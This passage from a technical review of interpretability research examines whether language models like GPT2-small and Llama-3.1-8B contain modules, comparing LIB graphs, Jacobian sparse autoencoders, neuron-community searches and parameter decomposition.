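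The original version would still work poorly on a layered graph, because it also subtracts γ for pairs of nodes that cannot have an edge. A simple change would be to subtract γ only for pairs in neighbouring layers. Two groups would then merge if the average weight of the possible edges between them exceeded γ, wherever they were in the network.

Researchers would still have to choose γ. If it is too low, everything merges into one group, and if it is too high, every node becomes its own group. They could try a range of values and look for groups that persist across many of them but not in shuffled graphs. Any problems with the logarithms or the average over text would also affect the score.

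### Can a better score rescue the modules?

Bushnaq and colleagues found dense interactions without using Q, which is the main objection to blaming the score. In their ablation test, an attention or MLP step of GPT2-small needed 5 to 20% of its edges, even with a generous allowance for lost performance. Five equal groups with no edges between them contain at most 20% of all possible edges, so a step that really needed 20% could have no more than five such modules. At 5%, the maximum would be twenty. A better score could therefore reveal a few large modules, but not hundreds of separate small ones.

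A better score also cannot fix a basis whose directions mix two modules, because no grouping of those directions can separate the modules. A few incorrect edges matter less. McDiarmid and Skerman show that deleting 1% of a graph's edges changes its modularity by less than 0.02, although the best grouping may change completely.

However, the ablation test does not resolve the objection about averaging, because it uses the same averaged weights and removes each edge for all tokens at once. If the model depended on a different 1% of the edges for each of twenty kinds of text, the test would count 20% of the edges as necessary. The density in GPT2-small could therefore come partly from combining many sparse patterns of interaction.

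This makes averaging over text a more serious concern than the choice of Q. Researchers could test for this problem by keeping the basis fixed and repeating the ablation separately on code, recipes and news. If each kind of text needed nearly as many edges as the full dataset, averaging would not explain the density. If each needed far fewer, and different ones, the single graph would have hidden much of the model's structure.

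## Are there modules among sparse features but not among directions?

After their experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues speculated that "the assumption of a linear non-overcomplete basis was wrong" for language models, meaning that the models have more features than dimensions. They thought this was why they had found neither interpretable features nor sparse interactions. If they were right, neither a better score nor more data could fix the problem.

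A comment below Apollo Research's post about the papers gives the same "best guess" that sparse, overcomplete representations are real and that coordinate axes therefore will not generally divide a language model well. The researchers also informally judged that features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made more sense to them than LIB directions, and they hoped to extend LIB to overcomplete sets.

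The models' inputs give this explanation some support. GPT-2 distinguishes 50,257 tokens, but GPT2-small has only 768 dimensions to represent them, so no basis can give each token its own direction. Token identities are also as sparse as features can be, because each position holds exactly one token. The addition networks had to represent only 113 numbers and an equals sign, which fit into their 128 dimensions. LIB partly worked on those networks and failed on the language models, as we would expect if superposition were the obstacle. Superposition would also explain the failure on TinyStories-1M. That model has only 64 dimensions, and the team had plenty of data for it.

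However, the team proposed the explanation after the fact, and none of their experiments tests it. It also might not apply to a whole model, since they noted that a model could use superposition in only some parts of its activation space. The position directions in GPT2-small, which LIB and PCA both found, may lie in a part without superposition.

### Three features in a plane

The three features 120 degrees apart from the first section show how superposition could hide modules. Give them the directions

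d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2),

and suppose that each one feeds only itself. The step reads the input along each direction, applies a ReLU, and writes the result back along the same direction:

F(x) = ReLU(d₁·x) d₁ + ReLU(d₂·x) d₂ + ReLU(d₃·x) d₃.

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative readouts of the other two, so the output equals the input. A graph of the features has three isolated links, and its Q is ⅔, the maximum for three groups.

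Now draw the graph in the ordinary axes, with each feature as the input a third of the time. LIB's formula gives these edge weights:

| | From the first axis | From the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| To the first axis | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| To the second axis | 0.18 | 0.53 |

For example, the second axis contributes −3/8 to the first output when the input is d₂ or d₃, and nothing when it is d₁. The root mean square of these three contributions is 0.31. All four possible edges exist, and the best grouping has a Q of only about 0.20.

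Rotating the axes does not help. A feature is spread over both axes unless it lies along one of them, and the features here lie along three different lines, so two axes cannot match them all. Every edge stays at or above 0.18 whatever angles one chooses for the input and output axes. The averaged matrix M also has two equal eigenvalues, so it does not determine which angle LIB uses, but no angle would remove the edges.

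The same thing could happen on a larger scale in GPT2-small. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a component of about 0.036 along each axis. With thousands of features, almost all of them would have a small component along every axis. Two groups of features that never interact would then share all their axes, and the graph of directions would look dense.

The links in the example are isolated only when one feature is active at a time, because two features that are active together weaken each other's readouts. Superposition therefore creates some interactions itself, and these stay small only if the features are sparse enough.

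### Jacobian SAEs

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find sparse features before looking for modules among them. An SAE has an encoder that gives each feature in its dictionary a score, and a decoder that adds up the directions of the active features to approximate the original activation. In a TopK SAE, the k features with the largest positive scores are active and the rest are set to zero. It is uncertain whether these features are variables that the network computes with.

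Developers usually train an SAE separately for each layer, so nothing encourages the features of one layer to depend on only a few features of the layer before. Lucy Farnik and three colleagues at the University of Bristol added this incentive in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on the inputs of an MLP and another on its outputs, then computed the Jacobian of the output features with respect to the input features. The training loss was

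reconstruction error of both SAEs + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where λ sets how strongly training favours small derivatives. A sum of absolute values like this one, called an L1 penalty, tends to push many entries close to zero while leaving a few large.

With about 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian has around a billion entries for each token. But only 32 features were active on each side, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries could be nonzero. This sparsity, together with a formula with only three matrix multiplications, made the method practical. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, versus 33 for one ordinary SAE.

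Farnik and colleagues used three of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They measured the share of Jacobian entries above small thresholds such as 0.01, and found it was much smaller than with ordinary SAEs. The size of the reduction depends on λ, and they show it in charts rather than as a single number. For Pythia-410M they chose λ = 0.5, at which replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions hurt the model's performance only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs. Larger penalties did more damage, nearly all of it in the SAE on the MLP's outputs. Automated interpretability scores for the features hardly changed.

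Some of the strongest links are easy to understand. In Pythia-410M, for example, one connects two features that both respond to the part of a negative contraction before the apostrophe, such as "didn" or "couldn".

### Do small derivatives mean weak interactions?

Even when a Jacobian entry is near zero, a larger change in the input feature could strongly affect the output feature. To check for this, Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature at a time and recorded how one output feature responded. Of 10,000 such responses, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% had some other shape.

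In a second test, on Pythia-410M, they lowered input features by 1, which is large relative to the median value of 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the output feature changed by nearly the amount predicted from the derivative. In most of the exceptions, the derivative was near zero but the output feature changed a lot, typically because it had switched off.

Such switches matter more than their small share of pairs suggests. If each of 32 output features had an independent 2.3% chance of behaving unexpectedly, at least one would do so in about half of all interventions. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often features switch across whole transformer blocks, which include attention as well as the MLP. It used public TopK SAEs that were trained on Pythia models without a Jacobian penalty. Removing one feature changed which features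 were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In these cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change, on average.

A graph based on derivatives among the active features misses these switches. Li measured the error in its predictions on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.74. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced the median error to 0.12.

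Much of the switching seems to come from the dictionary rather than the model. The TopK rule keeps only a fixed number of features active, so when one feature's score rises, it can displace another that the model computes separately. With SAEs that keep every positive score, features switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. Li also inserted the predicted features back into Pythia-70M and tested how well they predicted the effect of an intervention on subject-verb agreement. Including the switches raised the average error from 0.146 to 0.285, which was worse than predicting no effect.

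Researchers who draw a graph of TopK features miss most of the change in the features if they ignore the switches, but including the switches may add links that come only from the competition for places.

### The dispute over scale

Counting entries above a threshold has another weakness, which a commenter pointed out below *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post announcing the method. If training only made all of an MLP's outputs smaller, every derivative would shrink by the same factor and fewer would exceed the threshold, so the interactions would appear sparser.

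For example, derivatives of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 all exceed a threshold of 0.01. Multiplying them by 0.4 gives 0.016, 0.008, 0.008 and 0.008, so only the first still exceeds the threshold, although their relative sizes haven't changed.

The post's author agreed with much of this and pointed to an appendix that discusses the problem. There, Farnik and colleagues compare different norms of the Jacobian, which are measures of its overall size. The Lp norm is

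(Σ |Jᵢⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and the larger p is, the more it depends on the largest entries. Halving every entry halves every norm. But if there is one entry of 1 and ten of 0.3, cutting the ten to 0.1 halves the L1 norm, from 4 to 2, while lowering the L4 norm by only 2%. In Pythia-70M, the penalty mainly reduced the L1 and L2 norms and left the higher ones about the same. The Jacobian had become slightly smaller overall, but most of the effect was a real increase in sparseness.

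This answers the objection for the comparison between Jacobian and ordinary SAEs, but not for another of the paper's results, that Jacobians are much sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights. The commenter's example was about this second comparison. The author agreed that it needed more data but did not consider it a central claim. The author also thought that dividing by the L4 norm or the largest entry was a more promising correction than dividing by the L2 norm, which depends too much on the many small entries.

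The commenter noted that these corrections would still leave some effects of scale. Stretching the model's activations along one output feature's direction increases all the derivatives of that feature, although the computation is the same. Multiplying each derivative by the input feature's typical value and dividing it by the output feature's typical value would cancel out the stretch.

The comparison with random weights matters because the method trains its dictionaries to have the property it then measures, and a flexible enough dictionary might find sparse links in any network. Farnik and colleagues found that the penalty increased sparseness much more in trained models than in random ones, which suggests that the penalty was detecting something the models had learned. The strength of this evidence depends on the unresolved question of scale.

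### Cutting the links between features

Removing links and measuring how much the model's output changes also avoids the problem of scale. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a project supervised by Stefan Heimersheim, one of the LIB researchers, did this with a test much like LIB's edge ablation. The team kept different numbers of the strongest links and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. A pair of SAEs gets a low score, which is better, if a few links are enough to preserve the predictions.

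Researchers tested Jacobian SAEs on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The total score across layers was only 8.5% better than with ordinary TopK SAEs. Jacobian SAEs were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. They were also much worse in the first layer, though the scores there were tiny and the researchers suspected they had chosen a poor value of λ.

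This gain is much smaller than the drop in large derivatives would suggest. The score also penalizes poor reconstruction, so lower accuracy can offset part of a dictionary's gain from sparseness. Results from a model this small may also not generalize to larger ones. Still, the result shows that a model with a much sparser Jacobian can't necessarily work without many more of its links.

Fillingham and colleagues also proposed Staircase SAEs, which let each layer reuse the features of all earlier layers. Ordinary SAEs can split a feature differently in each layer, which creates unnecessary links. For example, if one layer has a single feature for countries and the layer before has a separate feature for each country, there may be nearly 200 links when one would be enough.

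Whether Staircase SAEs made the interactions sparser depends on how you count links. Across whole transformer blocks in the small model, they did 63% better than TopK SAEs relative to the number of possible links, but 29% worse in absolute terms. The two measures differ because Staircase SAEs have larger dictionaries, which allow many more links. In GPT2-small, the relative score improved by 38.7%. The researchers warn that adding inactive features can improve the relative score, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT2-small needs fewer links in total.

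### SAEs on random networks

Even if SAE features are easy to interpret, they may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The team, which overlaps with the one behind Jacobian SAEs, had a language model explain each feature from examples of text, then use the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples really activated the feature.

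The explanations often worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They worked little better than chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The random networks therefore preserved some of the structure of the text, and the SAEs captured it.

In the random models, however, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues conclude that interpretability scores alone do not show that an SAE has found features the model uses in its computation.

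Code has its own vocabulary, so features that respond to single tokens of code will tend to be active in the same documents, even in an untrained network. A group of code features is therefore evidence of a code module only if the features also interact.

### Groups of features that are active together

Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues did not divide their graphs into modules. These sparse graphs could therefore be as hard to divide as the random graphs described in the first section.

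Combining the Jacobians of many tokens into one graph would also be difficult, because most possible links would be based on very little data. In a sample of web text, half of the pairs of Pythia-70M features that ever fired together did so on three tokens or fewer, while the average was 179.

Other researchers have looked for groups of features without measuring interactions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied about 16,000 SAE features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b. They recorded which features were active within the same block of 256 tokens in 50,000 documents, then grouped features that tended to occur together. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

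The researchers called these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain, because features in the same group also tended to have similar directions. In two tests, the match between the groups and the directions was 74 and 954 standard deviations closer than chance would produce.

But an edge in this graph means only that two features are active in the same stretch of text. The features for semicolons and curly brackets could have a strong edge even if neither affected the other. All the features come from the same layer, so none feeds into another within the graph. Li and colleagues compared their groups with shuffled labels and random directions, which shows that the pattern is real but not that the model processes the groups separately.

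*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) also groups features that are active together, but considers only rarely active ones. In preliminary experiments, removing frequently active features made the model's text incoherent. Excluding these features from the analysis could make the groups look more separate than they are, because a feature that is active on most kinds of text is likely to connect modules.

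### When the dictionary is too large

Large dictionaries can also produce false modules. The addition networks receive only 12,769 different pairs of numbers. A dictionary could have one feature for each pair before the MLP and another for each pair after it. Every activation would then have a single active feature, and the graph would consist of 12,769 isolated links, with a Q of 0.9999. An untrained network would give the same result. The graph would also no longer show the trained network's real groups, one for each frequency.

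Real SAEs are far from this extreme, but some dictionaries divide computations very finely. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) describes an example from transcoders, which are wide, sparse substitutes trained to reproduce an MLP's output. In this example, each sum has its own feature, like an entry in a lookup table.

The choice of dictionary matters even when its size stays the same. Li trained SAEs on the same two layers of Pythia-70M from six random starting points and tested how well one run's graph could be reconstructed from another's. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.22 when features were matched one to one and 0.57 when each feature could correspond to a combination of several. A module found with one dictionary might therefore be divided differently, or not appear at all, with another, so choosing a dictionary raises the same problem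 as choosing a basis.

SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, about 100 SAE features can account for most of how Pythia-70M handles subject-verb agreement, while accounting for half takes about 1,500 neurons. This is good evidence that sparse features can describe a single task compactly. But removing the part that the SAEs fail to reconstruct severely disrupts the model. A complete graph would need extra nodes for this remainder, and they could connect features that otherwise look separate.

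The addition networks have known groups, so they would be a good test of whether sparse features reveal modules better than LIB does. One could train SAEs of several sizes on each network, weight the links by interaction instead of joint activity, and check whether the resulting groups match the frequencies. The groups should appear with different starting points and dictionary sizes, but not in networks with random weights. If the method passed, comparing GPT2-small with a version that has random weights would make a result on GPT2-small much easier to interpret.

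## Do modules appear among neurons or pieces of the weights?

Retraining an SAE on the same model can produce different features, but the model's neurons and weights stay the same. In 2026 several teams went back to treating neurons as the parts of a language model, and one of them used the Leiden algorithm to search for groups of neurons. Some of the LIB researchers have also been trying to divide up the weights instead of the activations.

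### Neurons inside the MLP

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons Meta's Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, left the highest-ranked ones unchanged and set the others to their average activations.

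About 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each token where it mattered, preserved nearly all of the preference. Setting only those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features, meaning small sets of features that account for a behaviour, were about the same size.

This was surprising because, in Pythia-70M, SAE features had described the same behaviour far more compactly than neurons. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had done so much worse. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no nonlinearity of their own, and switching to the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate estimate of each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference.

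LIB's graph has nodes before and after each MLP but none inside it, so these neurons could not have appeared there.

A small circuit can still have dense connections. Arora and colleagues also took the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed the weakest links between them. They needed about 100,000 links, or roughly 100 per neuron, to preserve 80% of the preference. That is similar to the 38 to 154 links per direction that LIB found in GPT2-small, although Arora and colleagues' links can join any two layers and LIB's join only neighbouring ones.

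The team grouped neurons by hand rather than searching for modules. In one circuit for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they sorted 23 of the 257 neurons into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. They say that grouping neurons automatically still needs a principled solution.

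### Do neurons have one job each?

Groups of neurons are easier to understand if each neuron has a single job. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

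*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a version of Llama responds both to a question about a password cracker and to one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, because the answers are John the Ripper and John.

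These findings make neurons better candidates for the nodes of a graph, but neurons with clear functions could still all depend on one another. A model may also use a great many neurons at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model and raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

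### A search for groups of neurons

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest successor to the search for modules in LIB's graphs. It looks for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together on many different prompts. Lucius Bushnaq, the lead author of the LIB paper, is a co-author.

The team ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, along with about half a million chosen for particular skills. For each prompt, they gave every MLP neuron at the last token a score for its influence on the model's top prediction:

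influence = |activation × derivative of log p with respect to the activation|,

where p is the probability of that prediction. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 has an influence of 0.6, which is roughly how much log p would change if the neuron were set to zero. The team kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where influence was spread over more neurons.

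They then drew a graph with neurons as nodes and linked two neurons if the number of prompts on which both appeared in the top five was at least eight standard deviations above the number expected by chance. For example, if two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts, they would share about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 30, so a link would require about 1,250 shared prompts. They weighted each link by how many standard deviations its count was above the expected number.

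They divided the graph using the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model, the score that avoids Q's resolution limit. They repeated the search at six resolutions, pooled the results, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they called communities. They also removed 17 neurons that were influential on more than 20% of prompts, but only after dividing the graph. These neurons are hubs, like the position directions in GPT2-small.

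### Testing the communities

The team checked the communities on about nine million new prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. They used three tests, each of which they could apply to all or only some of the layers a community spans:

- Removing the community must change the prediction substantially.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the 17 hubs must also change it substantially.
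- Keeping only the community and the hubs in those layers must leave the prediction nearly the same.

The second test rules out layers that hardly affect the prediction, since any group would pass the third test there.

The team measured changes by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 would mean the altered model gave that token a probability of 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 would mean 50%. The first two tests required a divergence of at least 0.7, and the third allowed at most 0.2.

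One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. If the model had been certain of the right token, a divergence that large would leave that token with a probability of less than 1%. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the six neurons and four hubs, out of 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

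The six neurons are partly interchangeable. On 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests, the team started with only the six neurons and the hubs switched on in those layers, then tried every combination of the six. Removing any one of them made almost no difference. The neuron with the strongest effect could produce most of the group's effect alone, but two others could replace it. Shilov and colleagues compare this to voting. Another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, is much more fragile, since removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

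Other communities determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", close parentheses, or help with multiplication. Most are simpler. A language model classified 42% of the communities found at one resolution as completing common phrases and another 20% as suppressing particular words. Only 3% dealt with grammar, but these accounted for 15% of the prompts that the classified communities explained.

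### How much of the model do they explain?

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure falls to 8.7% if the same community has to pass in four or more layers together, and to 3.3% for twelve or more. A community of at most 16 neurons passed on 6.7% of the prompts.

Even on these prompts, a community explains only what the MLPs in certain layers contribute to the prediction, because attention and the MLPs in the other layers run normally during the tests. Predictions on the other 90% of prompts might depend on larger groups, or on small ones that the search missed.

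Some communities would pass by chance, because the search tries thousands of them on many selections of layers. To estimate how many, the team shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In an experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9% of test prompts and the real ones covered 9.9%. Most of the coverage therefore reflects real groups, but chance could account for about 29% of it.

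Searching at six resolutions covered nearly twice as many prompts as the best single resolution, which covered only 5.7%. If the LIB team searched their language models' graphs at only one resolution, they may have missed groups they would have found at others.

### Are the communities modules?

The communities may not be modules, because a link in the neuron graph shows only that two neurons tend to influence the prediction on the same prompts, not whether they interact.

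If six neurons in different layers each made words starting with a vowel slightly more likely, and none affected the others, they would form a strong community with no interactions inside it. The voting in the "an" community suggests something similar, although the experiments do not rule out links between its neurons. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to compute in successive steps and others only to reinforce one or two directions across several layers.

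The grouping of SAE features by joint activity has the same weakness, but the evidence here is stronger because the neurons had to influence the prediction as well as be active, and because the team then tested the groups by intervening on the model. These tests show that the model can do without most of the other neurons in the chosen layers. They do not show how much information the community receives from other layers or sends to them, which would determine whether it is the kind of module LIB was designed to find.

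The Leiden algorithm also puts each neuron in only one community at a given resolution, so it can separate neurons that work together if one of them also has another role. Because the search covers only the last token, it misses mechanisms that work across several positions. In "2 + 5 =", for example, some neurons may process the numbers where they appear and others may add them at the end.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026?

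The two searches differ in almost every respect, as the table shows.

| | LIB graphs (2024) | Neuron communities (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Nodes | Directions before and after each component | Neurons inside the MLPs |
| Edges | One direction affects another in the next layer | Two neurons influence predictions on the same prompts |
| Use of the data | Averages each interaction over all tokens | Picks the top neurons on each prompt, then counts pairs |
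| Score | A version of Q on logarithmic weights | Constant Potts Model at six resolutions |
| Tests of the groups | None reported | Removing the group or keeping it almost alone |

The better result therefore cannot be attributed to any single change. Llama-3.1-8B may be more modular than GPT2-small, or the new method may search for a kind of group that is easier to find.

Picking neurons separately for each prompt probably helped, because it keeps rare patterns visible. The "an" community passed its tests on 20,339 prompts, or about 0.2% of the total. Under LIB's root mean square, an interaction confined to those prompts would keep only about 5% of its strength.

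The choice of nodes may matter just as much, but it does not settle whether the original problem was a bad basis or superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, and GPT2-small has 3,072 and 768. The neurons form a basis inside the MLP, but the directions they write along in the residual stream are overcomplete. LIB was used to look for modules in the residual stream, where no basis can give every neuron its own direction.

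Changing one thing at a time would separate these explanations. The simplest experiment would be to run the community search on GPT2-small's neurons. If it found groups there, the difference would not come from the model. Repeating the search with LIB directions in place of neurons would then show how much the result depends on the choice of nodes.

### Splitting the weights

Attention layers have no neurons of this kind, so an analysis of neurons leaves them out. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects different parts of a model to need different tools, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLPs already fairly tractable and favours parameter decomposition for attention.

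Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into pieces, each of which should carry out a small part of what the network has learned. The two-channel step from the first section shows the idea. In the turned axes, its table of weights has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). This is the sum of two simpler tables:

- rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), the channel that passes its number on unchanged
- rows (3/2, −3/2) and (−3/2, 3/2), the channel that triples its number

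Many other pairs of tables have the same sum, such as one table with the top row of the original and another with the bottom row. If each input uses only one of the channels, it needs just one table from the pair above but both tables from the split by rows. Looking for pieces that are rarely needed therefore recovers the channels. This also works if the two channels are equally strong, a case in which nothing in LIB favors the right axes.

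The method came from some of the same researchers who built LIB. Their original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), gave each piece a value for every weight in the network, so each piece took as much memory as the network itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, made the pieces much smaller. It splits each weight matrix W into a sum

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

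where piece c reads the activation along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

A second network, trained alongside the pieces, gives each one an importance g_c between 0 and 1 at every token. A piece with an importance of 0 should be removable, in whole or in part, without affecting the output. More precisely, the output should stay nearly the same if W is replaced by

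W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ

for any choice of multipliers m_c between g_c and 1. The training rewards a low total importance, so that the network needs as few pieces as possible on each input.

The "any choice" requirement stops the method from inventing pieces. If it split one mechanism into ten copies, each able to do the whole job on one kind of text, each copy would look rarely needed. But switching on all ten would make the output ten times too large, so the split would fail the test. An ordinary SAE has no such safeguard against splitting features too finely.

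Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, on toy networks with known mechanisms, parameter decomposition has recovered the right pieces even when they were spread over several neurons or layers, or worked on features in superposition. They then applied a new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model. The earlier stochastic method tried random choices of multipliers because no one can check them all. VPD also searches for the choices that do the most damage.

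### Pieces of a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD divided its 24 weight matrices into pieces, 9,972 of which were ever needed. The model used an average of 205 of these, or about 2%, at each token. In separate runs, the total in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when VPD was allowed up to eight times as many pieces. The number of features in comparable sparse dictionaries grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. VPD therefore seems to depend less than sparse dictionaries on an arbitrary choice of size.

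The pieces do not reproduce the model perfectly. Keeping only the pieces that had some importance at each token raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about what it was after 12% of its training. This increase is more than twice the limit of 0.1 in LIB's edge ablation, although VPD removed pieces from every matrix at once and LIB cut edges in one step at a time.

The stricter test gave worse results. After 20 rounds of searching for the most damaging multipliers, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions. After 160 rounds the divergence was 25, which means the output was ruined. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but the result still weakens the claim that these pieces are the model's real mechanisms.

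In attention layers, the pieces often spanned several heads, which compute their attention separately. VPD found a query piece, applied to the current token, and a key piece, applied to earlier tokens, that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the interaction between the two pieces removed most of this attention in all of those heads. This differs from the common description of one head as responsible for attending to the previous token. A graph with heads as nodes would have divided the mechanism among several nodes.

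Whether the model is modular depends on how the word is defined. Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. The model uses 205 of its 9,972 pieces per token, which fits that definition but does not show that the pieces form separate groups. Those 205 pieces could all interact with each other, and the sets used on different tokens could overlap heavily.

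The researchers developed a way to merge pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because most pieces were easy enough to interpret on their own. They traced links between pieces on particular prompts but did not divide the whole model into modules.

### Back to GPT2-small

It is unclear how well VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model five examples of text, four that used a piece and one that did not, and asked it to pick the one that did not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With VPD's pieces, the language model succeeded 37% of the time on GPT2-small but only 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B.

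Their own method reached 68%, 62% and 57%. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, whereas VPD uses the model's final output. It also ties each piece to a sparse feature of the activations, which determines when the piece is active. This makes the pieces easier to interpret, but they depend on a trained dictionary, as SAE features do. The method also drops VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, so a good score on the judge's test is weaker evidence that the pieces are separate mechanisms.

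Cao and colleagues also divided all 72 weight matrices of GPT2-small into 442,368 pieces. They then looked for a circuit, already found by other researchers, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found pieces for several of its steps, including one that responds to repeated names. Deleting a pair of pieces from one attention head strongly reduced its attention to the repeated name.

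To connect the pieces, they scored each link by

mean(g₂ e₁) × (u₁ · v₂),

where e₁ is how much the first piece writes and g₂ is 1 when the second piece is active and 0 otherwise. The score is large when the two pieces tend to be active together and the direction that the first writes is close to the direction that the second reads. It therefore measures interaction as well as joint use, which the links between neurons in Llama did not. Cao and colleagues used the scores to trace the known circuit and a few other examples, and did not search the full graph for groups.

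## Are the language models themselves densely interdependent?

The simplest explanation of the LIB graphs is that they were roughly right, and GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M have no modules. This claims much more than the experiment showed, because a densely interdependent model would look dense in every reasonable description, and Bushnaq and colleagues got dense graphs in two bases, LIB and PCA.

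"Reasonable" has to exclude descriptions that would make any network look modular, such as a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible input. Even with those excluded, there are far too many descriptions to test, so each failed search for a modular one supports the claim only a little.

Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m features in superposition needs at least on the order of m log m parameters. This limits how sparse such a network can be without losing abilities, but the minimum is low. Ignoring a constant factor, it is about 20 parameters per feature for a million features. The theorem also does not establish whether the network's links form groups.

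### Three kinds of density

A model can be dense on a single input, on average over many inputs, or because all its parts share a few resources.

Density on a single input means one prediction depends on a large share of the possible interactions. The evidence that language models are dense in this sense is mixed. About 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama, but models in the Gemma 3 family needed more than a fifth of their neurons per token to keep their loss nearly unchanged.

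A graph averaged over many inputs can be dense even if each prediction uses only a few links, because different inputs may use different links. LIB's graphs were averaged this way, so they cannot show that individual predictions are dense. But even if each prediction is sparse, the model may not be modular, because its features might combine differently from one input to the next.

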